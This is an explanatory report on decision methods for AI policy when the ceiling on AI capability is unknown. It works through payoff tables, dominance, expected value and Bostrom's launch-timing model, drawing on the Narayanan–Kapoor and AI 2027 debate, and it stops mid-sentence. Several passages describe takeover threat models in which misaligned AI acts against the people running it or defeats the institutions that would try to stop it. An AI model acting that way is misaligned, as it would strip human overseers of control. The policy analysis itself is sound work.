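# Decision methods for AI strategy when an intervention may help or harm

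## How an unknown limit on AI capability can turn help into harm

Governments, companies and foundations that try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) must choose policies before anyone knows how capable it will become. Often this uncertainty matters little. For example, requiring developers to report accidents is useful whether AI becomes a better office tool or can reason better than whole research institutes. But some policies would protect people in one of those futures and hurt them in the other. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several methods for such cases, and they do not all lead to the same choice.

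The unknown limit is the *capability ceiling*, the highest level of ability, relative to humans, that AI can reach in the period that matters for the decision. Under a *low ceiling*, AI stays near the level of expert humans and their institutions, while under a *high ceiling* it goes far beyond them. A *sign-uncertain intervention* is an action that is better than doing nothing in some plausible states of the world and worse in others. A *credence* is the probability someone assigns to a claim, so a person with a credence of 0.4 in a high ceiling thinks it is 40% likely. Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of how actions lead to outcomes, or the value of those outcomes.

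### Where a ceiling could lie

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists possible limits on AI capability from highest to lowest. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unbalanced game and might fail to predict a chaotic system. Lower limits could come from the energy and matter of a single solar system, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and training data that leave out whatever people never put into words. Progress might also stall before reaching any of these limits because of some weakness in the system that started it.

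Several of these limits weaken over time. The limits of silicon could matter a great deal to a ten-year policy and hardly at all to a fifty-year one, which is why the definition refers to a period. The speed of AI progress matters for the same reason. Ord thinks it particularly likely that each round of AI improving AI has some minimum duration, which would limit how fast capability grows but not the level it can reach. Over a short enough period, slow growth and a low limit look much the same to a policymaker.

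The definition also compares AI with humans, so "far beyond" needs a standard. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually every task. They have in mind tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A high ceiling means, roughly, that AI can meet this standard. Physics and the theory of computation would still limit such a system, so it would not be omnipotent.

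### Two policies that change sign

The clearest published account of the problem is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, will transform economies over decades while people and organisations stay in control of it. They contrast this with the expectation of a superintelligence that people may be unable to control. They think the normal future is a much better forecast, but they admit they could be wrong and point out that a defence against the dangers of one future may add to the dangers of the other.

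Nonproliferation here means policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on hardware, licences for building advanced models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the ceiling on AI capability is high, these policies leave powerful AI with a handful of actors, few enough for governments to watch. If one of those actors builds something dangerous, there is some chance of stopping it before copies spread.

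Now suppose the ceiling on AI capability is low. Restriction still leaves only a handful of actors, which reduces competition. Thousands of applications come to depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model exposes every application built on it at once, much as worms aimed at Microsoft Windows spread through the uniform networks of the 2000s. One leak of a model's weights, or one successful training run by an adversary, also undoes the policy, and by then governments may have neglected every other defence. Only researchers inside a few companies have the access they need to look for faults.

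Most of these links, including those from restriction to market concentration and shared flaws, hold however capable AI becomes. The value of containment, however, depends on the capability ceiling. If one uncontrolled system could do irreversible damage that no ordinary defence would stop, keeping such systems in few hands may justify a lot of market concentration. If ordinary defences can cope, the concentration brings almost no benefit.

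Open models, by contrast, put capable AI in the hands of hospitals, small firms, security teams and academics, but also criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to gain more than attackers in many areas, because defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses and repair them first. Wide access also reduces any one company's control. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result *resilience*, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep functioning. Their best evidence comes from computer security. In a 2026 follow-up, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe automated bug-finding tools that have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of defence. They concede that defenders adapted painfully, after a period when fifteen-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline.

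That precedent supports only the low-ceiling case, because a bug-finder has no aims of its own. Under a high ceiling, the release happens in the same way and nobody can recall the copies, but the defenders' AI may not work for the defenders. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), that if the AI systems on both sides are misaligned, meaning that they act against the intentions of the people who run them, there is no defence to strengthen.

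Neither camp accepts that its preferred policy could help or harm depending on the limit on AI capability. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that nonproliferation does harm wherever the limit lies, because central control encourages designs that give AI systems more autonomy and access to resources. The AI Futures Project calls the trade-off over open models a strawman. Its members do not propose banning open models while leaving corporate AI alone, and they expect the large companies to reach dangerous capabilities first. The nonproliferation efforts they have in mind are mostly rules for those companies or treaties between states. They think these would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control of AI.

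The complaint about the label "nonproliferation" is fair. It covers both a licence that only three firms can afford and a treaty that slows those same three firms, though the two have opposite effects on competition. A decision-maker therefore has to ask whether a specific, detailed policy would help or harm on balance. But anyone who has not yet joined a camp still faces two groups of informed people, each confident that the other's favoured policy would do damage.

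### The dispute over a ceiling near human level

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably grow indefinitely. But they compare AI with people who use AI, because people have always extended their abilities with tools and AI is one more tool. On that comparison, they see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two. They expect relatively few real-world tasks to be like chess, where AI far outperforms humans. In many other tasks, they think, much of the error is irreducible because the events are partly random, and skilled humans already come close to the best possible score. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

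The AI Futures Project answers that superintelligence is a meaningful idea and can be reached. Its members borrow a joke from a 2017 paper on the impossibility of "super-sized machines". Nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though whether a long thin snake is larger than a person depends on the definition of size. Likewise, Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew, even if ranking him against Einstein may be hopeless. The members agree that some error is irreducible, but they see no reason why the limit should lie exactly where humans now stand. Forecasting has improved several times since Philip Tetlock began to test forecasters systematically in the 1980s, and at each stage a sceptic could have mistaken the current record for the maximum.

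This reply is a good argument against being confident that the limit is low, but it does much less to show that the limit is high. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the limit of forecasting skill could be anywhere, including the present level. The reply also largely omits the comparison with humans who use tools. Narayanan and Kapoor made that complaint in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that human performance rises with better tools, and that forecasting, unlike chess, gives no decisive advantage to whoever computes most. They added that the important limits on AI's power lie outside the machine, in building and deploying it, so a better design cannot remove them.

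The number and speed of AI systems seem a stronger reason to take a high ceiling on capability seriously. Even if no single AI ever surpassed the best human, a developer could run millions of copies, each many times faster than a person. For reasons like these, Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at or near human level unlikely if one includes collectives of AI systems. They also warn that the level at which progress flattens out will remain hard to predict.

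Results from 2026 make it hard to believe in a limit near the level of individual experts in fields where a computer can check the answer. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's achievements a finite-time blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, and draft patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. AI has so far looked weaker at open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced by conducting research on their own.

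In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agreeing that AI able to do virtually everything top humans do, but faster and cheaper, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They still disagree about the upper limit on AI capability. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. His policy advice has changed less. With Kapoor and Bommasani, he expects highly capable models to stay widely available and wants the response to centre on resilience.

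A policymaker who follows this exchange faces deep uncertainty in every part of the definition. The camps disagree about how capability leads to harm and about the probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too poorly grounded to use. People also disagree about values, such as how much liberty a state may take away to guard against a danger that many reasonable citizens do not believe in.

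### Harmful or merely useless

A policy based on a wrong guess about the ceiling on AI capability may do damage, or it may just waste money. The joint statement in Asterisk contains an example of the harmless kind. Both camps want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company that tells nobody. If the ceiling is low, the monitoring will find nothing, and the only loss will be the public money spent on it.

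By the strict definition, even this watch is sign-uncertain, because under a low ceiling it is worse than doing nothing by the cost of its salaries. In a true reversal, the policy's mechanism causes the damage, so the policy would do harm under one of the ceilings even if it cost nothing. A watch that cost nothing would do no harm under either ceiling. Even at no cost, nonproliferation would concentrate the market under a low ceiling, and releasing an uncontrollable model would be a disaster under a high one.

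The remedies also differ. When a policy is merely useless in the wrong state, making it cheaper fixes most of the problem. Efficiency doesn't help when the policy becomes harmful. A better-run nonproliferation regime, for example, concentrates the market more. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction when they ask for policies that remain "helpful, or at least not harmful" if their key assumptions fail. They count transparency rules and whistleblower protections among these policies.

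### Why meeting halfway can fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think politicians' usual approach of compromising between the two camps is unlikely to work. Policies such as transparency help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent, so they need no compromise. The disputed policies conflict because guarding against a superintelligence calls for central control over AI, while guarding against people who misuse AI or hoard its benefits calls for spreading power and access.

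A half-implemented policy may also deliver much less than half of its benefit. Containment, for example, does little unless it is nearly complete. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI trails the most advanced systems by a few months at most. A government that licenses the leading developers but tolerates open-weight models therefore delays public access to new capabilities by only those few months. To extend the delay, it must restrict open weights, then online access to capable models, then perhaps what researchers may publish, and each step reduces liberty and competition. If it stops partway, it has caused some of the concentration and achieved little containment. If containment later fails, a society that relied on it alone suffers more than one that never relied on it.

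Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that each worldview is a coherent whole, so if theirs is wrong, it is probably entirely wrong. If they are right about that, aiming at the middle with a policy designed for a moderately superhuman AI also means preparing for a future that neither side expects.

Some mixed policies may still be sensible. A delay of a few months can be worth having if defenders use it, and Kapoor and Narayanan allow that testing models before release could provide such time. They call compromise healthy in research funding, where funding one question does not interfere with answering another. They also hedge in their advice on open models, which is to promote them cautiously and be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes. Whether a halfway policy is sensible depends on what it would achieve under each possible ceiling on AI capability, so a general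 dislike of extremes is not enough reason to choose one.

The decision-maker first lists the options, the ceilings on AI capability that seem possible, and the value of each option under each ceiling. If they are willing to put credences on the ceilings, they can weight the outcomes by them. Otherwise, they can compare worst cases, or how far each option might fall short of the best one available. Either way, they should test the result against many more than two futures. They then choose between committing to one option, dividing effort among several, and giving up some value for an option that can be reversed. The last and hardest question is whether the evidence reliably shows if an option helps or harms at all, and the answer can undermine every earlier step.

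## Setting out the options, the possible ceilings and the payoffs

Decision theorists usually lay out such a choice as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a possible state of the world, and each cell gives the consequence of that option in that state. *Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2014) gives the example of someone who must walk or take a bus to an appointment without knowing how heavy the traffic is. In this report, the rows are AI policies and the columns are capability ceilings. Every decision method works from this table, so a badly built table leads to bad advice whichever method the decision-maker uses.

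### Who decides, and compared with what

The available options depend on who is making the decision. A government can license developers, a foundation can fund research, and a company can decide only what to do with its own models. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, uses the term *structural uncertainty* for doubt about how a decision is set up, including its scope, the body responsible, the timing and the horizon. The paper is about AI in public services, where enthusiasm for an AI solution can lead officials to skip defining the problem. The warning applies equally to AI strategy, because nobody can list the options until someone sets the scope.

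The decision-maker also needs a single baseline, usually doing nothing, which means that existing laws and plans continue. This option has a payoff of zero, but it could still end in disaster under a high ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the effects of inaction are uncertain in direction as well as size. The table records only how much better or worse each policy would be than doing nothing. Measuring payoffs this way leaves the gaps between options within a column unchanged, but it can change which option has the best worst case, because the zero in one column may describe a much worse world than the zero in the other.

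An option needs enough detail for one person to carry it out and another to check that they did. "Limit proliferation" is too vague, but it could become "From next year, require a licence to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power, and ban the publication of such models' weights." With that much detail, an analyst can ask which firms could afford the licence.

### Defining ceilings by what AI could defeat

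Labelling the columns by how smart AI becomes can lead to arguments about what intelligence means. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects depend on its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and people who reject their forecasts can still accept this point. The joint statement in Asterisk likewise defines strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) by what AI systems can do, such as work autonomously and coordinate as well as top humans.

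When an intervention may help or harm, the best threshold between a low and a high ceiling is the point at which the intervention might switch from one to the other. Restriction helps mainly if ordinary defences would fail. The decision-maker can therefore call the ceiling high if the AI systems that someone could build and run within the next ten years could defeat the institutions that would try to stop them, such as armed forces, police, banks and network security teams, when those institutions also have AI.

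A less intelligent model can sometimes pass this threshold when a more intelligent one does not. For example, a model no better than a good engineer might pass it if a hundred million copies worked together, while a model that proves theorems no mathematician can follow might not.

The columns must also describe something the decision cannot change. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book set the standard for such tables, required states to be causally independent of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong otherwise. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes him more likely to pass.

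A government would repeat this mistake if it labelled its columns "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". Restriction has drawbacks in both columns, so it would look pointless, even though its purpose is to make the catastrophe less likely. Even a ceiling can raise this problem, because a strict treaty might stop anyone from building the most capable systems. The government can avoid the problem by defining the ceiling as what AI could do within the period, against the defences that would exist, if the government did nothing. Any effect of the policy on AI or on the defences then belongs in the payoff.

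### Variables that travel with the ceiling

How high the ceiling is, how fast progress will be and how hard AI is to align are separate questions, although people who expect a high ceiling often also expect fast progress and AI that is hard to align, and people who expect a low one often expect the opposite. The AI Futures Project, in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues separately against slow diffusion, against strict speed limits on progress, against the idea that superintelligence is impossible or meaningless, and against relying on control without alignment. A reader could accept some of these arguments and reject others. In Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor allow that their framework might remain useful if strong AGI arrived gradually, so for them speed matters as well as the level reached.

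Bundling such variables together can produce a false reversal. Suppose a government considers waiting two years for better evidence before it writes any binding rules. These invented payoffs compare waiting with writing the rules now:

| | Low ceiling | High ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slow progress | +10 | +15 |
| Fast progress | −5 | −40 |

The rows show that waiting helps if progress is slow, because the rules improve, and harms if progress is fast, because the rules arrive too late. The ceiling affects only the size of the benefit or harm. An analyst who considers only two futures, "low and slow" (+10) and "high and fast" (−40), wrongly concludes that waiting helps under a low ceiling and harms under a high one. The analyst might then spend a research budget on the ultimate limits of AI, when tracking the pace of recent progress would have been more useful.

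Sometimes the effect of another variable does depend on the ceiling. In the Asterisk statement, the AI 2027 team expects methods of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If so, the difficulty of alignment matters much more under a high ceiling than under a low one. The decision-maker can give such a variable its own columns or average over it within each cell, but should record which method was used.

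### A worked example

Suppose a national government has to choose a policy for the next ten years. It has four options, and all the numbers are invented:

| Option | Low ceiling | High ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restrict | −20 | +60 |
| Spread | +30 | −80 |
| Prepare | −2 | +25 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

*Restrict* is the nonproliferation package of licences, export controls and a ban on open weights. Its payoff of −20 is the harm from market concentration and shared flaws, and its payoff of +60 is the value of containment minus that harm.

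*Spread* means paying for open model releases, promoting competition and making sure defenders have capable AI. Its +30 stands for cheaper services and greater resilience, and its −80 stands for the release of uncontrollable systems.

Under *Prepare*, the government restricts nobody for now. It hires technical staff, sets up an early warning system and drafts the licensing law, so that it can restrict later if AI turns out to be heading for a high ceiling. These preparations reduce the payoff by 2 whatever the ceiling. If the ceiling is high, restricting later keeps 45% of the benefit of *Restrict*, which allows for late warnings and for models that have already spread. The payoff under a high ceiling is 0.45 × 60 − 2 = 25.

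The units are arbitrary, but the proportions between payoffs matter. A gain of +60 is three times the size of a loss of −20. Ranking the outcomes would not be enough, because most of the methods add, subtract or average these numbers.

Each payoff also depends on assumptions. Restrict's +60, for instance, could be an average over whether enforcement works. The policy might be worth +80 if containment succeeds and −20 if it fails, because the harm from market concentration would remain. With an 80% chance of success, the average is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−20) = 60. With a 20% chance, it is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × (−20) = 0, so restriction would be no better than doing nothing even under a high ceiling. Prepare would then be worth −2 under both ceilings, because preparation lowers the payoff by 2 and the ability to restrict would add nothing.

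Narayanan and Kapoor expect enforcement to be hard because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, states and rich organisations can easily afford the training, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the barrier. A government that finds this convincing should change the +60 payoff but need not change its credence in a high ceiling.

An outcome can also be described in too little detail to score. Thoma's *Decision Theory* explains a test from the philosopher James Joyce, under which a description is incomplete if some further circumstance would make the decision-maker like the outcome more or less. "A handful of companies control all advanced AI" fails the test because it leaves out whether those companies still answer to courts and voters, which matters a great deal.

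### Why dominance rarely settles the choice

One option *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, writes w(c, s) for the value of option c in state s, so option d dominates option c if w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) for every s and w(d, s) > w(c, s) for at least one. Decision theorists agree that one should discard dominated options. Manski thinks the hard part is choosing among those that remain.

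In the example, all four options remain. Spread is best under a low ceiling and Restrict under a high one. Prepare loses less than Restrict under a low ceiling and does far better than Spread under a high one. Doing nothing remains only because preparation reduces the payoff by 2. Without that reduction, Prepare's payoffs would be (0, +27) and it would dominate doing nothing.

This result was predictable, because an intervention that helps in some states and harms in others can neither dominate doing nothing nor be dominated by it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations in which one decision rule is best in every state are "rare and uninteresting".

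Dominance gives a decisive answer if the analyst drops one of the possible ceilings from the payoff table. A government certain of a low ceiling would find that Spread dominates every other option, and one certain of a high ceiling would find that Restrict does. Dominitz and Manski warn that listing too few states makes good options look dominated. Manski calls strong belief without credible support *incredible certitude*, and when rivals hold contradictory beliefs of this kind, he calls them *dueling certitudes*. Listing too many states is also a mistake, because almost any bad policy can avoid being dominated if the analyst adds a far-fetched future in which it does best.

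### A ceiling in the middle

AI might also become superhuman in only some domains. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that weaker AI systems will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will surpass the human range altogether. The mix would then be temporary, but if it lasted ten years, it would still span the whole period relevant to the government's decision.

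Whether Spread helps would then depend on the domain. If AI becomes superhuman at finding software flaws and companies can install repairs quickly, wide access helps the defenders, as it does under a low ceiling. If AI becomes superhuman at designing pathogens while vaccines still take months to test and produce, one open release could do terrible damage, even if no AI could defeat a country's institutions in general. Both could be true at once, so a policy that covered every model would help in one domain and harm in another, and no single threshold between low and high ceilings would separate help from harm.

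Adding the middle ceiling therefore means adding a new row as well as a new column. The new row is the option to restrict models with dangerous biological skills and leave the rest open, which makes little sense for the government if the only possible ceilings are low and high.

No table can include every such distinction. Bradley suggests including a feature if the choice is sensitive to it and the decision-maker can judge it. Savage called a table that includes everything relevant a "grand world" problem, and real tables are "small world" simplifications. According to Thoma, Joyce thinks it rational to rely on a small table to the extent that one has good reason to believe the full table would lead to the same choice. The two-column example meets that standard only if the middle ceiling is unlikely or would not change the choice.

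### Errors in filling in the table

A missing option is the easiest error to overlook, because the table gives no sign of it. Dominitz and Manski describe research on "consideration sets", the shorter lists from which people often choose instead of considering every available option. Without the Prepare row, a government that wants to act must bet on the ceiling by choosing Restrict or Spread. With that row, it can choose Prepare, whose payoff is 35 points lower than Restrict's if the ceiling is high but 18 points higher if the ceiling is low.

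Another common error is changing the baseline between rows. Suppose advocates of restriction compare Restrict with doing nothing, but compare Spread with Restrict. Spread's payoffs become 30 − (−20) = +50 and −80 − 60 = −140. These figures correctly measure Spread against Restrict, but listing them beside Restrict's −20 and +60, which are measured against doing nothing, makes Spread look much more extreme than it is.

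The parties may also enter their own values into the payoffs as if they were facts. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people consider extinction unfathomably bad because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Someone with this view might replace Spread's −80 with −8,000, while agreeing with everyone else about what would happen and how likely it is. Someone who thinks the state has no right to restrict people on the basis of a disputed belief might find −20 far too mild for Restrict.

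Manski wants society to set the values and researchers to set the states. An official can do this by first describing the outcome in each cell of the table, then asking the parties to score it. If their scores differ widely, the official can keep a separate table for each party instead of averaging the scores. If the same option ranks first in every table, the government can act without resolving the dispute over values.

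## Weighting outcomes by how likely each ceiling is

The most familiar way to choose from a payoff table is to multiply each payoff by the probability of its column and add up the results. The sum is the option's *expected value*, the average payoff someone would get by taking the same gamble many times. If p is the government's credence in a high ceiling, its credence in a low one is 1 − p, and the formula is:

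expected value = (1 − p) × payoff under a low ceiling + p × payoff under a high ceiling

For Restrict, this gives (1 − p) × (−20) + p × 60 = −20 + 80p. The same steps for the other options give:

| Option | Expected value | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restrict | −20 + 80p | −12 | +4 | +20 |
| Spread | 30 − 110p | +19 | −3 | −25 |
| Prepare | −2 + 27p | +0.7 | +6.1 | +11.5 |
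| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Break-even credences

Two options have equal expected value at their *break-even credence*. For Spread and Prepare, 30 − 110p = −2 + 27p, so p = 32/137, or about 0.23. For Prepare and Restrict, −2 + 27p = −20 + 80p, so p = 18/53, or about 0.34. Spread is therefore best below 0.23, Prepare between 0.23 and 0.34, and Restrict above 0.34. Doing nothing is never best, because Spread beats it when p is below 0.27 and Prepare beats it when p is above 0.07.

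People can disagree a lot about the ceiling and still agree on the policy. An official with a credence of 0.4 and another with a credence of 0.9 should both choose Restrict. But officials at 0.2 and 0.4, who are much closer together, should choose opposite policies.

The break-even credences also depend on the payoffs. Restrict's payoff of +60 is based on an 80% chance that containment works. If that chance is 50%, Restrict's payoff falls to +30 and Prepare's to +11.5, and the government should restrict only if p is above 0.49. At 20%, it should not restrict even if it is certain of a high ceiling. Someone who doubts that governments can enforce restrictions may therefore oppose them as firmly as someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible.

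Small errors in p matter less than the sharp boundaries suggest. Suppose the government chooses Prepare because it estimates p at 0.33, when the evidence better supports 0.4. At 0.4, Restrict has an expected value of 12 and Prepare 8.8, so the error reduces the expected value by 3.2.

### What a study of the ceiling would be worth

Suppose the government's credence in a high ceiling is 0.3, and it could commission a study that would reveal the ceiling for certain before it has to choose. It would then choose Spread if the ceiling is low and Restrict if it is high, for an average of 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39. Without the study, its best option is Prepare, worth 6.1. The difference, 32.9, is the *value of information*, the most the government should give up to get the study.

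No real study would be so reliable. Suppose the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever ceiling is true. It would report a high ceiling with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. That report would raise the government's credence in a high ceiling to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and the government would restrict. A report of a low ceiling would reduce that credence to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10, and the government would choose Spread. The average payoff with the study is 23.6, so the study is worth 17.5.

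A study that was right only 54% of the time would have no value, because its result would move the credence to 0.33 or 0.27 and the government would choose Prepare either way. The 80% study would also have no value to a government that starts at 0.9, because a report of a low ceiling would lower its credence only to 0.69 and it would still restrict. That government should spend its research budget on whether restrictions can be enforced, since the answer could still change its decision.

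These calculations assume the study's accuracy is known. But nobody has tested a method of predicting the limits of AI against a known answer, as opinion polls are tested against election results, so the accuracy is another judgment. Overestimating it makes the research look more valuable than it is.

### Forming and revising the credence

The credence p is the probability that AI could, within ten years, defeat the institutions that would try to stop it, which is the threshold for a high ceiling. It is easier to estimate in two parts, first the probability of AI that can do virtually everything top humans do, and then the probability that such AI, if it arrives, could defeat those institutions. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, p is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, ignoring the smaller chance that weaker systems could defeat the institutions by sheer numbers.

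Published forecasts mainly address the first question. In the joint statement in Asterisk, three members of the AI 2027 team gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as the years by which they thought strong AGI had an even chance of arriving. Each therefore considered it more likely than not within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor have declined to give probabilities, although they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

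To revise a credence, the decision-maker estimates how many times more likely the new evidence is under a high ceiling than under a low one, then multiplies the odds by that ratio. A credence of 0.3 in a high ceiling means odds of 3 to 7. Evidence that is twice as likely under a high ceiling changes the odds to 6 to 7, a credence of 0.46. In the worked example, a ratio of just 1.2 would raise the government's credence from 0.3 to the point where Restrict overtakes Prepare.

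An impressive result may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If people who expect a low ceiling and people who expect a high one both predicted the result, it is no reason to move from one view to the other. If one new training method improves scores on ten tests, the improvements share a cause, so multiplying the odds once for each test counts the same evidence ten times.

### What the results of 2026 show

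The camps' 2025 statements included several claims about what AI could not do, or would not do soon, and the one about discovery has proved least accurate. In November 2025 both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The Caltech mathematician Lin Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, describes more than seven hundred mathematical papers that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, and a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced on November 20. Lin thinks machines now do mathematics better than any person who has ever lived. Both camps should conclude that they underestimated the speed of progress, even if one objects that mathematics needs no experiments and so is not quite "science".

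Both camps expected much faster progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. They said AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence for one camp over the other.

The two groups had also explained in advance why they would read such scores differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests measure the wrong thing, so a model could beat every expert on a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace a programmer. The AI 2027 team agrees that there is a gap between benchmark performance and real work but thinks it is smaller, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

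The evaluation group METR measures an AI model by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated this measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months, and that the update, which adds much longer tasks, shows some abilities still improving exponentially. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day.

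METR found models weaker at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that in one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a program, but much less well when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

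These results also do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Only a long record of forecasts on real events could settle the forecasting prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized one set of persuasion tests for asking people to give up nothing, or only a small sum such as a £20 bonus.

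Evidence about recursive self-improvement is the most likely to divide the camps. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the joint statement that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can take METR's judgment into account but cannot check it. METR also thought much of that evidence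 was open to several interpretations.

Even a confirmed doubling would be evidence more about speed than about the ceiling. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim behind the expectation of superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Evidence that AI is heading towards automated research supports the direction, but doesn't show how far the process would go or how much power the resulting systems would have outside a computer.

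Narayanan and Kapoor's case now rests mainly on that gap between ability and power. They and Bommasani call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of change in society to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. Narayanan adds that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a good argument about hospitals and law firms, which can take years to adopt a tool, but a weaker one about attacks on computer networks, because an attacker does not need the victim to adopt anything.

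In the worked example, the 2026 results might raise the probability of AI that can do virtually everything top humans do from 0.6 to 0.8. If the chance that such AI could defeat well-equipped institutions stays at 0.5, p rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and the government should restrict. Someone who accepts every mathematical result but puts that chance at 0.25 gets p = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and should choose Spread. Proofs and benchmark scores are weak evidence about which estimate is right. Better evidence would come from attacks on realistic systems whose defenders also have AI.

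### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses expected value to ask when, if ever, people should launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone. He takes a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and measures those interests mainly in expected years of life.

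His simplest model offers two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone immediately with probability x, it increases life expectancy when:

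(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%

In the general version, m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch and m₁ the risk after a successful one, while q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after. Life expectancy is 1 divided by the yearly risk, so launching is better when:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The acceptable risk depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing remained incurable, the acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. Such a ceiling on what AI can do for medicine would therefore cut the acceptable risk by about two-thirds. The same ceiling might also make AI less able to kill everyone. Risk and benefit are separate inputs in the model, so anyone who uses it to study capability ceilings has to change both together.

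Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a price, because 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. If the risk starts at x₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[x₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Otherwise, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that is a risk of 18.6%. When it removes 50% a year, it is 3.4%, because waiting for a safer system then takes less time. These are some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

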